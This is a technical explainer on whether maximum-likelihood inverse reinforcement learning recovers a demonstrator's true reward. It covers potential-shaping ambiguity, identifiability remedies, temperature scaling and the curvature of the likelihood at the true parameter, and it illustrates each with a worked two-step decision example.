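# Does maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning recover the true reward? Stationary points, local concavity and the assumed discount

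## What does maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning estimate?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function behind a demonstrator's recorded behaviour, such as a taxi driver's routes or a garage manager's repair log. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this rule and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

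Maximum likelihood is one way to make that search precise. The learner assumes a model of how someone with a given reward would act. A list of numbers θ, the reward parameter, determines the reward, and the learner chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The hope is that this θ matches θ*, the demonstrator's own reward parameter, but the procedure optimises only the fit to the actions.

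### The decision model

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

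Much of the theory assumes a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of known features with weights θ. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ would set how much each mile or turn lowers the reward.

A demonstrator who maximised reward perfectly would never take an inferior action. One slip in the records would then have probability zero under any reward that ranked the actions correctly, and the likelihood would be useless. The usual remedy is to let the demonstrator value randomness a little. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a bonus for randomising lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes, and every possible set of demonstrations then has some probability. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero for a certain choice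 and largest when all actions are equally likely. The demonstrator maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t [ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + β H(π(· | sₜ)) ],

where the temperature β is the weight on entropy.

The policy that solves this problem is the soft-optimal policy, and two functions describe it. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is what action a in state s is worth, counting everything that follows. The soft value V(s) is what it is worth to be in state s before choosing. Each defines the other:

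Q_θ(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_θ(s′), summing over next states s′

V_θ(s) = β log Σ exp(Q_θ(s, a) / β), summing over actions a

π_θ(a | s) = exp( (Q_θ(s, a) − V_θ(s)) / β )

If there is a fixed last step, the calculation starts there, where Q equals the reward because nothing follows, and works back to the first step. Otherwise, the learner iterates the two equations until they agree. The log-sum-exp in the middle line is a softened maximum that exceeds the largest Q-value by at most β times the log of the number of actions. The policy concentrates on the best action as β shrinks towards zero and approaches choosing actions uniformly at random as β grows.

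### The log-likelihood

A trajectory τ is a record of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability is a product of the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action and the chance of each transition. Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

If the transition probabilities are known, θ appears only in the last sum. The other terms are constants. They raise or lower the whole graph of the log-likelihood without moving its highest point, so the learner can drop them and maximise

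ℓ(θ; τ) = Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = (1/β) Σ [ Q_θ(sₜ, aₜ) − V_θ(sₜ) ].

This is the trajectory log-likelihood. It still depends on the transition probabilities through Q and V, because the learner has to know where a choice could have led to judge how likely it was. If θ also describes something unknown about the transitions, the transition terms themselves stay in the likelihood. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning branches of the subject, therefore distinguish a full likelihood, which keeps the transition terms, from a partial likelihood, which contains only the action terms.

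The population log-likelihood L(θ) is the expectation of ℓ under the demonstrator's true behaviour, as though the learner had unlimited data. The empirical log-likelihood is the average of ℓ over the finite set of observed trajectories. Both formulas here weight every step equally, but some papers, including *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), multiply the term for step t by γ^t.

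### A two-step example

A small decision problem illustrates most of what can happen. The demonstrator first picks action a, which leads to state y, or action b, which leads to state z. Both actions give a reward of 0. In y, the action "up" gives a reward of θ and "down" gives −θ. In z, there are also two actions, and both give 0. The episode ends after this second choice. The temperature and the discount are both 1, and the true θ is 1.

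Working backwards, we get a soft value for y of log(e^θ + e^−θ), about 1.127 at θ = 1. There is no reward at z, but its soft value is log 2, about 0.693, because there are two options to randomise over. The choice probabilities follow from these values.

- In y, the demonstrator goes up with probability e / (e + e^−1) ≈ 0.881.
- At the start, the demonstrator picks a with probability (e + e^−1) / (e + e^−1 + 2) ≈ 0.607.

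Multiplying along each path gives the whole distribution of trajectories.

| Trajectory | Total reward | Log-likelihood | Probability at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then up | θ | θ − log(e^θ + e^−θ + 2) | 0.534 |
| a, then down | −θ | −θ − log(e^θ + e^−θ + 2) | 0.072 |
| b, then either action (each) | 0 | −log(e^θ + e^−θ + 2) | 0.197 |

The probability of choosing a at the start is the same for θ = 1 and θ = −1, because y is equally attractive whichever of its two actions is the good one. The learner can therefore infer the sign of θ only from the choice made in y.

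### Climbing the log-likelihood

There is usually no formula for the best θ, so learners search for it by gradient ascent, starting from a guess θ₀ and repeating the update θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α ∇L(θₖ). The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of L in each entry of θ. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and the step size α sets how far to move. For a linear reward with γ = 1, the gradient is 1/β times the difference between the feature totals in the demonstrations and the feature totals that π_θ would produce. With finite data and random transitions this holds only approximately, as Gleave and Toyer note in their derivation. If the recorded drivers make fewer left turns than the model's drivers, the update lowers the weight on left turns. In the two-step example, the single feature is +1 for up, −1 for down and 0 elsewhere. At θ = 0 all four trajectories are equally likely and the model's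 average is 0, while the demonstrator's average is 0.534 − 0.072 ≈ 0.462. The slope is therefore 0.462, and the first step increases θ, towards the true value.

A stationary point is a θ at which the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent stops there. In one dimension, the graph is level at such a point, which can be the top of a hill, the bottom of a valley, or a flat stretch on a slope. In several dimensions, it can also be a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. We cannot tell from a zero gradient alone which of these a point is, or whether a hilltop is the highest one. A false maximum is a local maximum of the log-likelihood that does not represent the true reward.

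The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, distinguishes the cases. It gives the curvature of L, which is how the slope changes as θ moves, in every direction through the point. With one parameter, it is the ordinary second derivative. If the gradient is zero and every curvature is negative, the point is a strict local maximum. If any curvature is positive, the point is not a maximum. If none is positive but some are zero, the test is inconclusive, and the top may be a level ridge along which many values of θ fit equally well.

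A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. For a smooth function, this means its curvature is never positive in any direction. Every stationary point of a concave log-likelihood is a global maximum. Many log-likelihoods are concave only near some point. This weaker property, called local concavity, helps an optimizer only once it is close to that point.

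### Where the method comes from

Econometricians were fitting such models well before the name "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept or replaced each bus's engine, weighing the cost of a replacement against the risk of a breakdown. From ten years of monthly data on 104 buses, Rust estimated the costs that would make these decisions optimal, a task he describes in a footnote as solving the "inverse" problem. His algorithm, nested fixed point maximum likelihood, has an inner loop that solves the decision problem for a trial set of parameters and an outer loop that adjusts the parameters to increase the likelihood. Rust compared assumed values of the discount factor. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold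 Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recounts that he tested a monthly factor of 0.9999 against a factor of 0 and rejected the latter with a p-value of 0.053.

In Rust's model, Zurcher's sensible decisions look random because he sees things about each bus that the data leave out, not because he values randomness. If these unseen factors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and are independent over time, Rawat and Rust show that his choice probabilities exactly match those of the soft-optimal policy, so both explanations of why people are unpredictable lead to the same likelihood. In Rust's model, the temperature measures how widely the unseen factors spread.

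Machine-learning researchers took up the problem around 2000. Their early methods looked for rewards that made the demonstrations optimal, or for policies that matched the demonstrator's feature totals. Neither criterion gives a unique answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved the ambiguity by choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature totals. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as in the table above, and the reward weights can be fitted by maximum likelihood. They applied the method to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On held-out trips,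 the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven.

When transitions are random, a distribution over whole paths treats a lucky outcome as something the agent could have chosen, so the modelled agent takes too much risk. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrects this by counting only the randomness in the actions, each given what the agent knows at the time. This gives the recursion for Q and V above, with a discount and a temperature added here.

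Another family of methods applies a softmax to ordinary Q-values, which assume optimal play from the next step onwards. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first presented in 2007), Neu and Szepesvári tuned a reward so that the resulting policy came close to the demonstrator's in squared error. Lopes, Melo and Montesano replaced squared error with likelihood in 2009. Using ordinary Q-values instead of soft ones changes the model's predictions. In the two-step example, the ordinary value of y is |θ| and that of z is 0, so at θ = 1 the probability of a is 0.731 instead of 0.607. No single θ in this model reproduces both 0.607 at the start and 0.881 in y. Unlike the soft value, |θ| also has a kink at zero, and Neu and Szepesvári had to use generalised derivatives because of this kind of non-smoothness.

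*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compared the 2009 likelihood method with the squared-error method and with MWAL, an algorithm that matches feature totals. One test was a sailing problem in which the reward is minus the time taken, and the demonstrator scored −11.76. With the full gradient, the likelihood method also scored −11.76, while squared error scored about −1,630 and MWAL about −15,440. The likelihood method also came first in a grid world with a narrow safe path, and the paper attributed the shortfalls mainly to runs stuck in local optima, which were more common with the other methods. The likelihood method reproduced behaviour well in these tests, but neither of the paper's measures evaluates the recovered reward. They are the score of the learned policy and the share of states where its best action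 agrees with the demonstrator's. The true sailing weights were known, but the comparison did not score the methods on how close they came to them.

### Why the reward matters, and not only the behaviour

Copying the demonstrator's policy is enough to predict the same demonstrator in the same surroundings. The reason to recover the reward is that it should still apply when the surroundings change. Suppose we swap the roads in the two-step example, so that a now leads to z and b leads to y. A learner that copied the old policy would still pick a with probability 0.607, but the demonstrator would now pick b with that probability. A learner that had found θ = 1 would predict this change by solving the recursion again.

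Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that one cannot work out a robot's best policy under new dynamics without an accurate reward. A learned reward can also help when the dynamics stay the same. Neu and Szepesvári point out that direct copying does badly in states the demonstrator avoids, because there are few data there, whereas a reward learned from other states still gives some information about them. Economists need the reward to predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been high and have varied little. Past data could not directly show what a tax cut would do, so the researchers estimated car owners' preferences and simulated the cut.

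All of this fails if the estimated reward is wrong in a way that can't be detected in the original environment. This can happen because some changes to a reward (potential shaping is the standard example) leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged in one environment but alter it in another.

So "does maximum likelihood recover the reward?" is really three questions.

1. Can the data determine the reward? If two rewards imply the same choice probabilities wherever the demonstrator goes, no quantity of data will separate them. A learner who saw only the opening move of the two-step example could never tell θ = 1 from θ = −1.
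2. Is the truth a peak of the likelihood? This asks whether the gradient vanishes at θ* and the surface curves downwards around it. The answer depends on whether the learner's model of the demonstrator is right, including the assumed discount, which may differ from the demonstrator's own.
3. Does the climb reach that peak? A search can stop at a false maximum or a saddle, or follow an approximate gradient to somewhere else.

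A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. If a log-likelihood has no false maxima but is flat along its top, a careful search always reaches the maximum, but many rewards attain it. Another log-likelihood may have its unique global maximum at θ* and lower local maxima nearby, where a search that starts in the wrong place will end. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2010 that standard gradient methods converge to the maximum-likelihood weights in their linear model, but this does not establish whether those weights are the demonstrator's.

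## Which parts of a reward can the likelihood determine?

Two rewards have the same likelihood if they lead to the same choice probabilities in every state the demonstrator can reach. When such rewards form a continuous family, the log-likelihood has a flat ridge at its maximum. Gradient ascent stops at a point on the ridge that depends on where it started.

### Potential shaping

If the reward can take any value for each state and action, there is always such a family. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

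r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a],

where the last term averages over the possible next states. This change is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Every action in s gains Φ(s) and loses the discounted potential of the state it leads to.

To see why behaviour stays the same, suppose that every soft value V(s) rises by Φ(s). The future part of Q(s, a) then rises by γ E[Φ(s′)], which cancels the same amount subtracted from the reward and leaves Q(s, a) higher by Φ(s). Since this increase is the same for every action in s, the log-sum-exp also rises by Φ(s), as supposed. The choice probabilities depend only on Q − V, so they do not change.

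In the two-step example, let Φ be −3 at y and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward adds 3 to action a at the start and subtracts 3 from both actions in y. The soft value of y falls from 1.127 to −1.873, so a is still worth 3 − 1.873 = 1.127. The table compares this reward with the true one and with a third, the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. The last column shows what each reward predicts on the swapped roads, where a leads to z and b to y.

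| Reward | a | b | up | down | Each action in z | P(a), original roads | P(b), swapped roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Shaped | 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0.607 | 0.004 |
| Log-probabilities | −0.500 | −0.933 | −0.127 | −2.127 | −0.693 | 0.607 | 0.393 |

All three rewards also give "up" a probability of 0.881 on the original roads, so we can't distinguish them using demonstrations there. On the swapped roads, their predictions differ greatly. The shaped reward still has a bonus of 3 for a, but a no longer leads to the state with the matching penalty. The log-probability reward gives every state a soft value of zero, so the future doesn't affect choices and the prediction is the same as for a learner who copied the old policy.

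### The full set of compatible rewards

Shaping is the only ambiguity of this kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, fix a discount γ below 1, a temperature β, known transitions and a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. They prove that the rewards for which π is soft-optimal are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a],

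where v is any function of the state. Each v gives one reward, and v is then the soft value function for that reward.

One half of the proof is a rearrangement. A soft-optimal policy satisfies β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]. Solving for r gives the formula with v = V.

For the other half, pick any v and define r by the formula. If v is the soft value from the next step onwards, then Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of this over actions is v(s), because the probabilities add up to one, so v solves the recursion for the soft value. No other function does. Suppose there were another solution, and let G be the most by which it exceeds v in any state. The recursion limits the gap in that state to γG, so G cannot be positive. The same argument, applied where the solution is furthest below v, shows that it cannot fall below v either.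 Hence v is the soft value, and the policy is π.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

Setting v to zero gives r = β log π, the log-probability reward in the table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this solution: if the reward is unrestricted, a learner can maximise the likelihood by fitting a classifier that predicts actions from states and taking its log-probabilities as the reward. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the learner has found the demonstrator's reward, or even that the demonstrator plans ahead, because the formula produces a compatible reward for every policy with positive probabilities,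 at every discount.

This result builds on potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 for demonstrators without an entropy bonus. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, so the shaping term depends on where the action leads. If the 3 in the table were a bonus for arriving in y, it would transfer to b when the roads were swapped, and the prediction would be right. The error arises because r(s, a) gives the action an average over next states that is valid only for the old transitions.

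When a perfectly optimal demonstrator acts in one environment, its behaviour is also compatible with many rewards that are not shaped versions of one another. For example, any positive θ makes "up" the best action in y. A soft-optimal demonstrator goes up more often when θ is larger, so the frequency of "up" removes this extra ambiguity. Magnac and Thesmar reached the corresponding result in econometrics in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) summarises it as showing that two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities under the same transitions and discount can differ only by a potential.

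### Flat directions of a linear reward

Most learners do not estimate a separate reward for every state and action. With a linear reward, the question becomes whether any change in the weights amounts to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) answers this for problems with a fixed finite horizon and no discounting. Its loss is β times the negative population log-likelihood, so the loss and the log-likelihood have the same flat directions.

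The kernel of a Hessian is the set of directions that it maps to zero. For a linear reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a direction ξ is in the kernel exactly when the reward parameters θ and θ + ξ produce the same distribution of trajectories. They also prove that the kernel is the same at every θ.

The proof rests on a formula for the curvature of the log-likelihood in direction ξ:

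−(1/β²) Σ E[ A_ξ(sₜ, aₜ)² ], averaging over trajectories of π_θ.

Here A_ξ is an action's advantage, which is how much more return it would give than the policy's average action if ξ were the reward weights and there were no entropy bonus. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the curvature is zero only if no action has an advantage over another in any state the agent can reach. This happens exactly when the reward with weights ξ is pure shaping on those states. Soft-optimal policies give every action a positive probability, so they all reach the same states, and the condition does not depend on θ.

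The two-step example shows this if we add a second feature that is +1 for a, −1 for both actions in y, and 0 elsewhere. The true weights are then (1, 0), and the shaped reward in the table has weights (1, 3). The second feature sums to zero along any path, so the log-likelihood has zero curvature in the second weight everywhere. Its curvature in the first weight is −0.5 at (0, 0) and about −0.393 at (1, 0). The ridge is a straight line through (1, 0) and (1, 3).

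A learner can therefore check for undetermined directions before estimating anything, by computing the Hessian at a convenient point such as θ = 0. If there are none at that point, there are none at any other θ. This check relies on the reward being linear in θ. If the reward were θ³ for "up" and −θ³ for "down", the curvature at θ = 0 would be zero even though different values of θ always give different policies.

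### What restores uniqueness

The original two-step example restricts the reward to one feature and has no ridge. Shaping adds the same amount to "up" and "down", whereas a change in θ moves them in opposite directions, so no change in θ is a form of shaping. The learner must assume that the true reward belongs to this restricted family, which in the example means knowing in advance that a and b are worth the same at the start.

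A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. According to Kang, the likelihood then determines the reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant potential Φ makes Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] the same for every action in each state s. The condition fails if, for example, states alternate between day and night whatever the demonstrator does, because adding a constant to every daytime reward then never changes the demonstrator's choices.

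The data can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. A state-only reward has n free parameters, which must fit the policy's n(k − 1) independent probabilities. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can fit the policy only if a system of linear equations has a solution.

**Anchor actions.** Economists usually specify the reward of one action in each state, such as doing nothing, and often set it to zero. If action a₀ has the known reward g(s), the formula for compatible rewards becomes an equation for the value function alone:

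v(s) = g(s) − β log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a₀].

This has a unique solution when γ is below 1, and the rewards of all other actions follow from it. The data must include the anchor action often enough to estimate its probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* relaxes the requirement, so that it is enough to know a weighted average of the rewards in each state. In medicine, for instance, the average could come from records of how patients fared under standard care.

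Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because for any policy some compatible reward satisfies it. The anchor therefore doesn't limit how well the reward fits the observed choices, but a wrong anchor still gives wrong predictions. Suppose the learner in the two-step example correctly sets b and the actions in z to 0, but also sets "down" to 0 when its true reward is −1. The learner then infers a reward of 2 for "up" and −1 for a. These rewards reproduce the original choices exactly, so the learner can't detect the mistake from the original data, but on the swapped roads they predict b with probability 0.919 instead of the correct 0.607.

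**Several environments.** A learner who sees the same demonstrator under different transitions can compare its choices to separate the rewards for a and b from the values of the states that follow. On the original roads, the log-odds of a over b are 0.434, which equals r(a) − r(b) + V(y) − V(z). Swapping the roads swaps V(y) and V(z) in this expression and changes the log-odds to −0.434. Adding the two equations gives r(a) = r(b), and subtracting them gives V(y) − V(z) = 0.434. The learner still can't determine a constant added to all first-step rewards or another added to all second-step rewards, but neither affects any choice.

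Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two agents with the same reward but different transitions (or different discounts). The two policies give one linear equation for each state and action, with the two value functions as unknowns. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine at least one value function up to a constant, the data determine the reward up to a constant. They warn that if the environments meet this condition but are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The method also assumes that the reward stayed the same when the environment changed.

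A deadline can also help determine the reward within one environment. As the end approaches, the demonstrator's policy changes but the reward per step does not, so the policy at each number of remaining steps provides a separate constraint on the reward. The supplement to *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a three-state example in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. In this example, seven steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not depend on time and the payoff at the end is known.

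**A least-squares choice.** In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select the compatible reward with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. This requires neither an anchor nor a second environment, and for a known γ below 1, exactly one reward meets the criterion. They prove that their estimate approaches this reward as data accumulate, provided that the class of policies they fit can represent the demonstrator.

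Belomestny and colleagues say that this selects a representative but does not remove the ambiguity. The smallest reward need not be the true one. Applying the same criterion to the two steps of the example gives rewards of 0.15 for a, −0.23 for b, 0.39 for "up", −1.61 for "down" and −0.23 for each action in z. These differ from the true values, and they predict b with probability 0.419 on the swapped roads. The criterion is useful for making an estimate stable and reproducible, but more data will bring the learner closer to this reward rather than the demonstrator's.

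### The temperature and the scale of the reward

All of these remedies take β as known. If it isn't, the scale of the reward is also ambiguous. Multiplying the reward and the temperature β by the same positive number multiplies every soft value by that number too. The choice probabilities depend only on Q/β and V/β, so they stay the same. In the two-step example, the log-odds of "up" over "down" are 2θ/β. If "up" is observed with probability 0.881, this ratio is 2, so θ = β, but the value they share is unknown. The data can't distinguish a demonstrator with a weak preference for "up" and little noise in its choices from one with a strong preference and more noise.

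Many papers set β to 1, which measures the reward in units of the temperature. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, for example, absorbs a known scale into the reward. If the true temperature is 2 and the learner assumes 1, every estimated reward is half its true size. Anchoring a reward at zero doesn't determine the scale, since zero stays zero at any scale, but knowing a nonzero reward difference does. If "up" is known to be worth 2 more than "down", then β must be 1.

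The error in scale is harmless for some purposes. The best policy without an entropy bonus is the same for r and for 2r, and predictions of how the same demonstrator will act in a new environment depend only on r/β, if the temperature hasn't changed. The scale matters when someone adds the learned reward to another quantity, such as a cost in dollars, or compares the strength of two people's preferences.

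A difference in randomness between demonstrators can look like a difference in what they want. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) addresses this by centring and normalising the rewards before estimating several temperatures. The paper applies its model to 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks. A version with four types of reward and three temperatures scored better than single-temperature models on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Within a reward type, birds with higher temperatures changed direction more and tended to be farther ahead on the route. Because the temperatures are relative to the chosen size of the rewards, they can rank storks that share a reward type by how consistently they pursue it, but they do not measure how much any stork cares about migrating.

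### What "recovers the true reward" can mean

How much of this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define a loss for each use. For imitation, the loss is the difference in return between the learned policy and the one it should match. For planning in a new environment, it is the return lost by not following the best policy there. If the goal is the reward itself, it is the distance between the learned and true reward functions. They then ask how large the loss could be across all true rewards compatible with the evidence.

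The shaped reward in the table has no imitation loss on the original roads. On the swapped roads, a planner using it without an entropy bonus would choose a, which appears to earn 3 but earns 0 under the true reward. The best plan, b and then "up", earns 1. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss instead of an arbitrary compatible reward. When the output is a reward, that choice may not be compatible with the data.

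There are therefore several meanings of recovery, each stronger than the one before.

1. **Up to shaping.** With known transitions, discount and temperature, unlimited data from one environment determine this much about an unrestricted reward, wherever the demonstrator can go. It is enough for imitation and for comparing policies in that environment, because shaping adds the same Φ(s) to the value of every policy that starts in s.
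2. **Up to a constant.** This is enough to predict choices under new transitions, provided that no action can end the episode early. It requires one of the extra assumptions above, and the assumption has to be true.
3. **Exactly.** This also requires the level and scale of the reward, which have to come from a known temperature and either an anchor or a restricted family.

For a linear reward with known temperature and discount, maximum likelihood can at best recover θ* up to a vector in the kernel of the Hessian. It can be guaranteed to recover θ* exactly only if that kernel is {0}. Other points on the ridge through θ* also give the demonstrator's policy, so they are not false maxima, but their predictions can still fail when the transitions change.

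## Is the true reward a stationary point with a concave neighbourhood?

Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward in the learner's family, with parameter θ*, and the learner knows the transitions, the temperature and the discount. Then θ* is a global maximum of the population log-likelihood, and the gradient there is zero. The log-likelihood is also strictly concave near θ* if the Fisher information matrix at θ* is non-singular, which means that it maps no nonzero vector to zero.

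### Why the true parameter is a maximum

Write p_θ(τ) for the probability of trajectory τ under parameter θ, and p* for the demonstrator's own distribution, which is p_θ at θ = θ*. The starting-state and transition terms are the same for every θ, so they cancel when we subtract one log-likelihood from another:

L(θ*) − L(θ) = E[ log( p*(τ) / p_θ(τ) ) ], averaging over the demonstrator's trajectories.

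The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p* and p_θ, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. It can't be negative, because log x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. Setting x = p_θ/p* and averaging over the demonstrator's trajectories shows that the average of log(p_θ/p*) is at most the average of p_θ/p*, minus 1. The average of p_θ/p* is the sum of p_θ over all trajectories, which is 1. So the average of log(p_θ/p*) is at most 0, and L(θ) never exceeds L(θ*).

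The expected log-likelihood at θ equals its value at the true reward only if p_θ and p* agree on every trajectory. Any other parameter with the same expected log-likelihood therefore produces the same behaviour, like the points on the ridges in the previous section. The argument doesn't use linearity or concavity. Liu and Harchaoui (2023), in *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance*, also write the expected negative log-likelihood as the KL divergence of p_θ from p* plus a constant, for maximum likelihood in general.

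Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the shortfall is also a sum over steps. Each step contributes the divergence between the demonstrator's choice probabilities and the model's in the current state, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. In the two-step example, the shortfall at θ = 0 is 0.222, with 0.023 from the first choice and 0.199 from the second. At θ = −1 it is 0.924, all from the second choice, because θ = 1 and θ = −1 give the same probabilities for the first choice.

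Since L is smooth, its gradient must vanish at θ*, but a direct proof explains more. The probabilities in each state add up to one whatever θ is, so their gradients add up to zero:

Σ π_θ(a | s) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) = Σ ∇π_θ(a | s) = 0, summing over actions a.

The left-hand side is the average gradient of the log-probability when the actions are drawn from π_θ. The demonstrated actions are drawn from π_θ*, so at θ* their gradient averages to zero in every state separately, although it is rarely zero for a single trajectory. In the example, the gradient is 0.538 for "a, then up" (probability 0.534), −1.462 for "a, then down" (probability 0.072) and −0.462 for any trajectory that starts with b (total probability 0.393). The probability-weighted sum is zero.

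The cancellation happens within each state, so it still holds when the steps are weighted differently. If the learner multiplies the term for step t by γ^t, each step's expected gradient is still zero at θ*, and its expected log-likelihood is still no higher at any other θ. The discounted likelihood therefore also has a global maximum at θ*, as long as the model is right.

### Curvature at the true parameter

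Let g be the gradient of log p_θ(τ) for one trajectory. Differentiating a second time gives

∇² log p_θ = ∇²p_θ / p_θ − g gᵀ,

where g gᵀ is the outer product, the table of all products of pairs of entries of g. Now take the average over the demonstrator's trajectories at θ = θ*. The first term becomes the sum of ∇²p_θ over all trajectories, which is the second derivative of the constant 1 and so is zero. This leaves

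Hessian of L at θ* = −E[g gᵀ] = −I(θ*).

The Fisher information I(θ*) is the covariance matrix of g, because g has mean zero at θ*. If a small change in θ would make some trajectories much more likely and others much less likely, g varies a lot between trajectories and the peak is sharp.

The covariance matrix I(θ*) has no negative eigenvalues, so L never curves upwards at θ*. It curves strictly downwards in every direction there if and only if I(θ*) is non-singular. In that case, L is also strictly concave in some neighbourhood of θ*, because its second derivatives are continuous. This holds for any smooth parametrisation of the reward, including a neural network.

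If I(θ*) is singular, the shape of the log-likelihood near θ* depends on how the reward is parametrised. With a linear reward, the log-likelihood is constant along a straight ridge and still concave. With a non-linear reward, the peak can be unique but unusually flat, as in the earlier example where "up" earns θ³ and "down" earns −θ³, when the true θ is 0. Near the peak, the log-likelihood is about 0.25 θ⁶ below its maximum, so even fairly large errors in θ hardly change the fit. With 10,000 trajectories, the typical error is about 0.014 in the reward but about 0.24 in θ.

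With a non-linear reward, there may also be no neighbourhood of θ* in which L is concave. Suppose "up" earns θ₁θ₂ and "down" earns −θ₁θ₂, and the true product is 1. Then (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit perfectly, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives a product of about 1.56 and fits worse, so L isn't concave between them. This happens however close together the two points are, because the maximisers of a concave function form a convex set and the ridge θ₁θ₂ = 1 is curved. Neural networks often have this kind of redundancy, since doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next can leave the output unchanged. For such a reward, θ* is still a global maximum and a stationary point, but theory that assumes local concavity doesn't apply directly.

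### What the information consists of

For a linear reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn the Fisher information into a sum over steps:

I(θ) = (1/β²) Σ E[ A_φ(sₜ, aₜ) A_φ(sₜ, aₜ)ᵀ ], averaging over trajectories of π_θ.

A_φ extends the advantage of the previous section to a vector with one entry for each feature. Each entry is how much more of that feature the agent can expect from this step on after taking action a than on average over the policy's actions. The earlier formula for the curvature in a single direction comes from this matrix.

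The gradient of log π_θ(a | s) is A_φ(s, a)/β, so a trajectory's gradient is the sum of its feature advantages divided by β. Squaring this sum produces cross terms between different steps, but they average to zero because the advantage at each step has mean zero whatever happened before it.

The table shows this calculation for the two-step example at θ = 1. The agent's expected amount of the feature is 0.762 after action a, zero after b, and 0.462 on average at the start.

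| Choice | Probability | Feature advantage | Contribution to the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, at the start | 0.607 | 0.299 | 0.054 |
| b, at the start | 0.393 | −0.462 | 0.084 |
| up, in y | 0.534 | 0.238 | 0.030 |
| down, in y | 0.072 | −1.762 | 0.224 |
| either action in z | 0.393 | 0 | 0 |

The first choice contributes 0.138 and the second 0.255 (allowing for rounding). Their sum, 0.393, matches the magnitude of the curvature found earlier, −0.393. More than half of the information comes from "down", a mistake the demonstrator makes in only 7% of trajectories.

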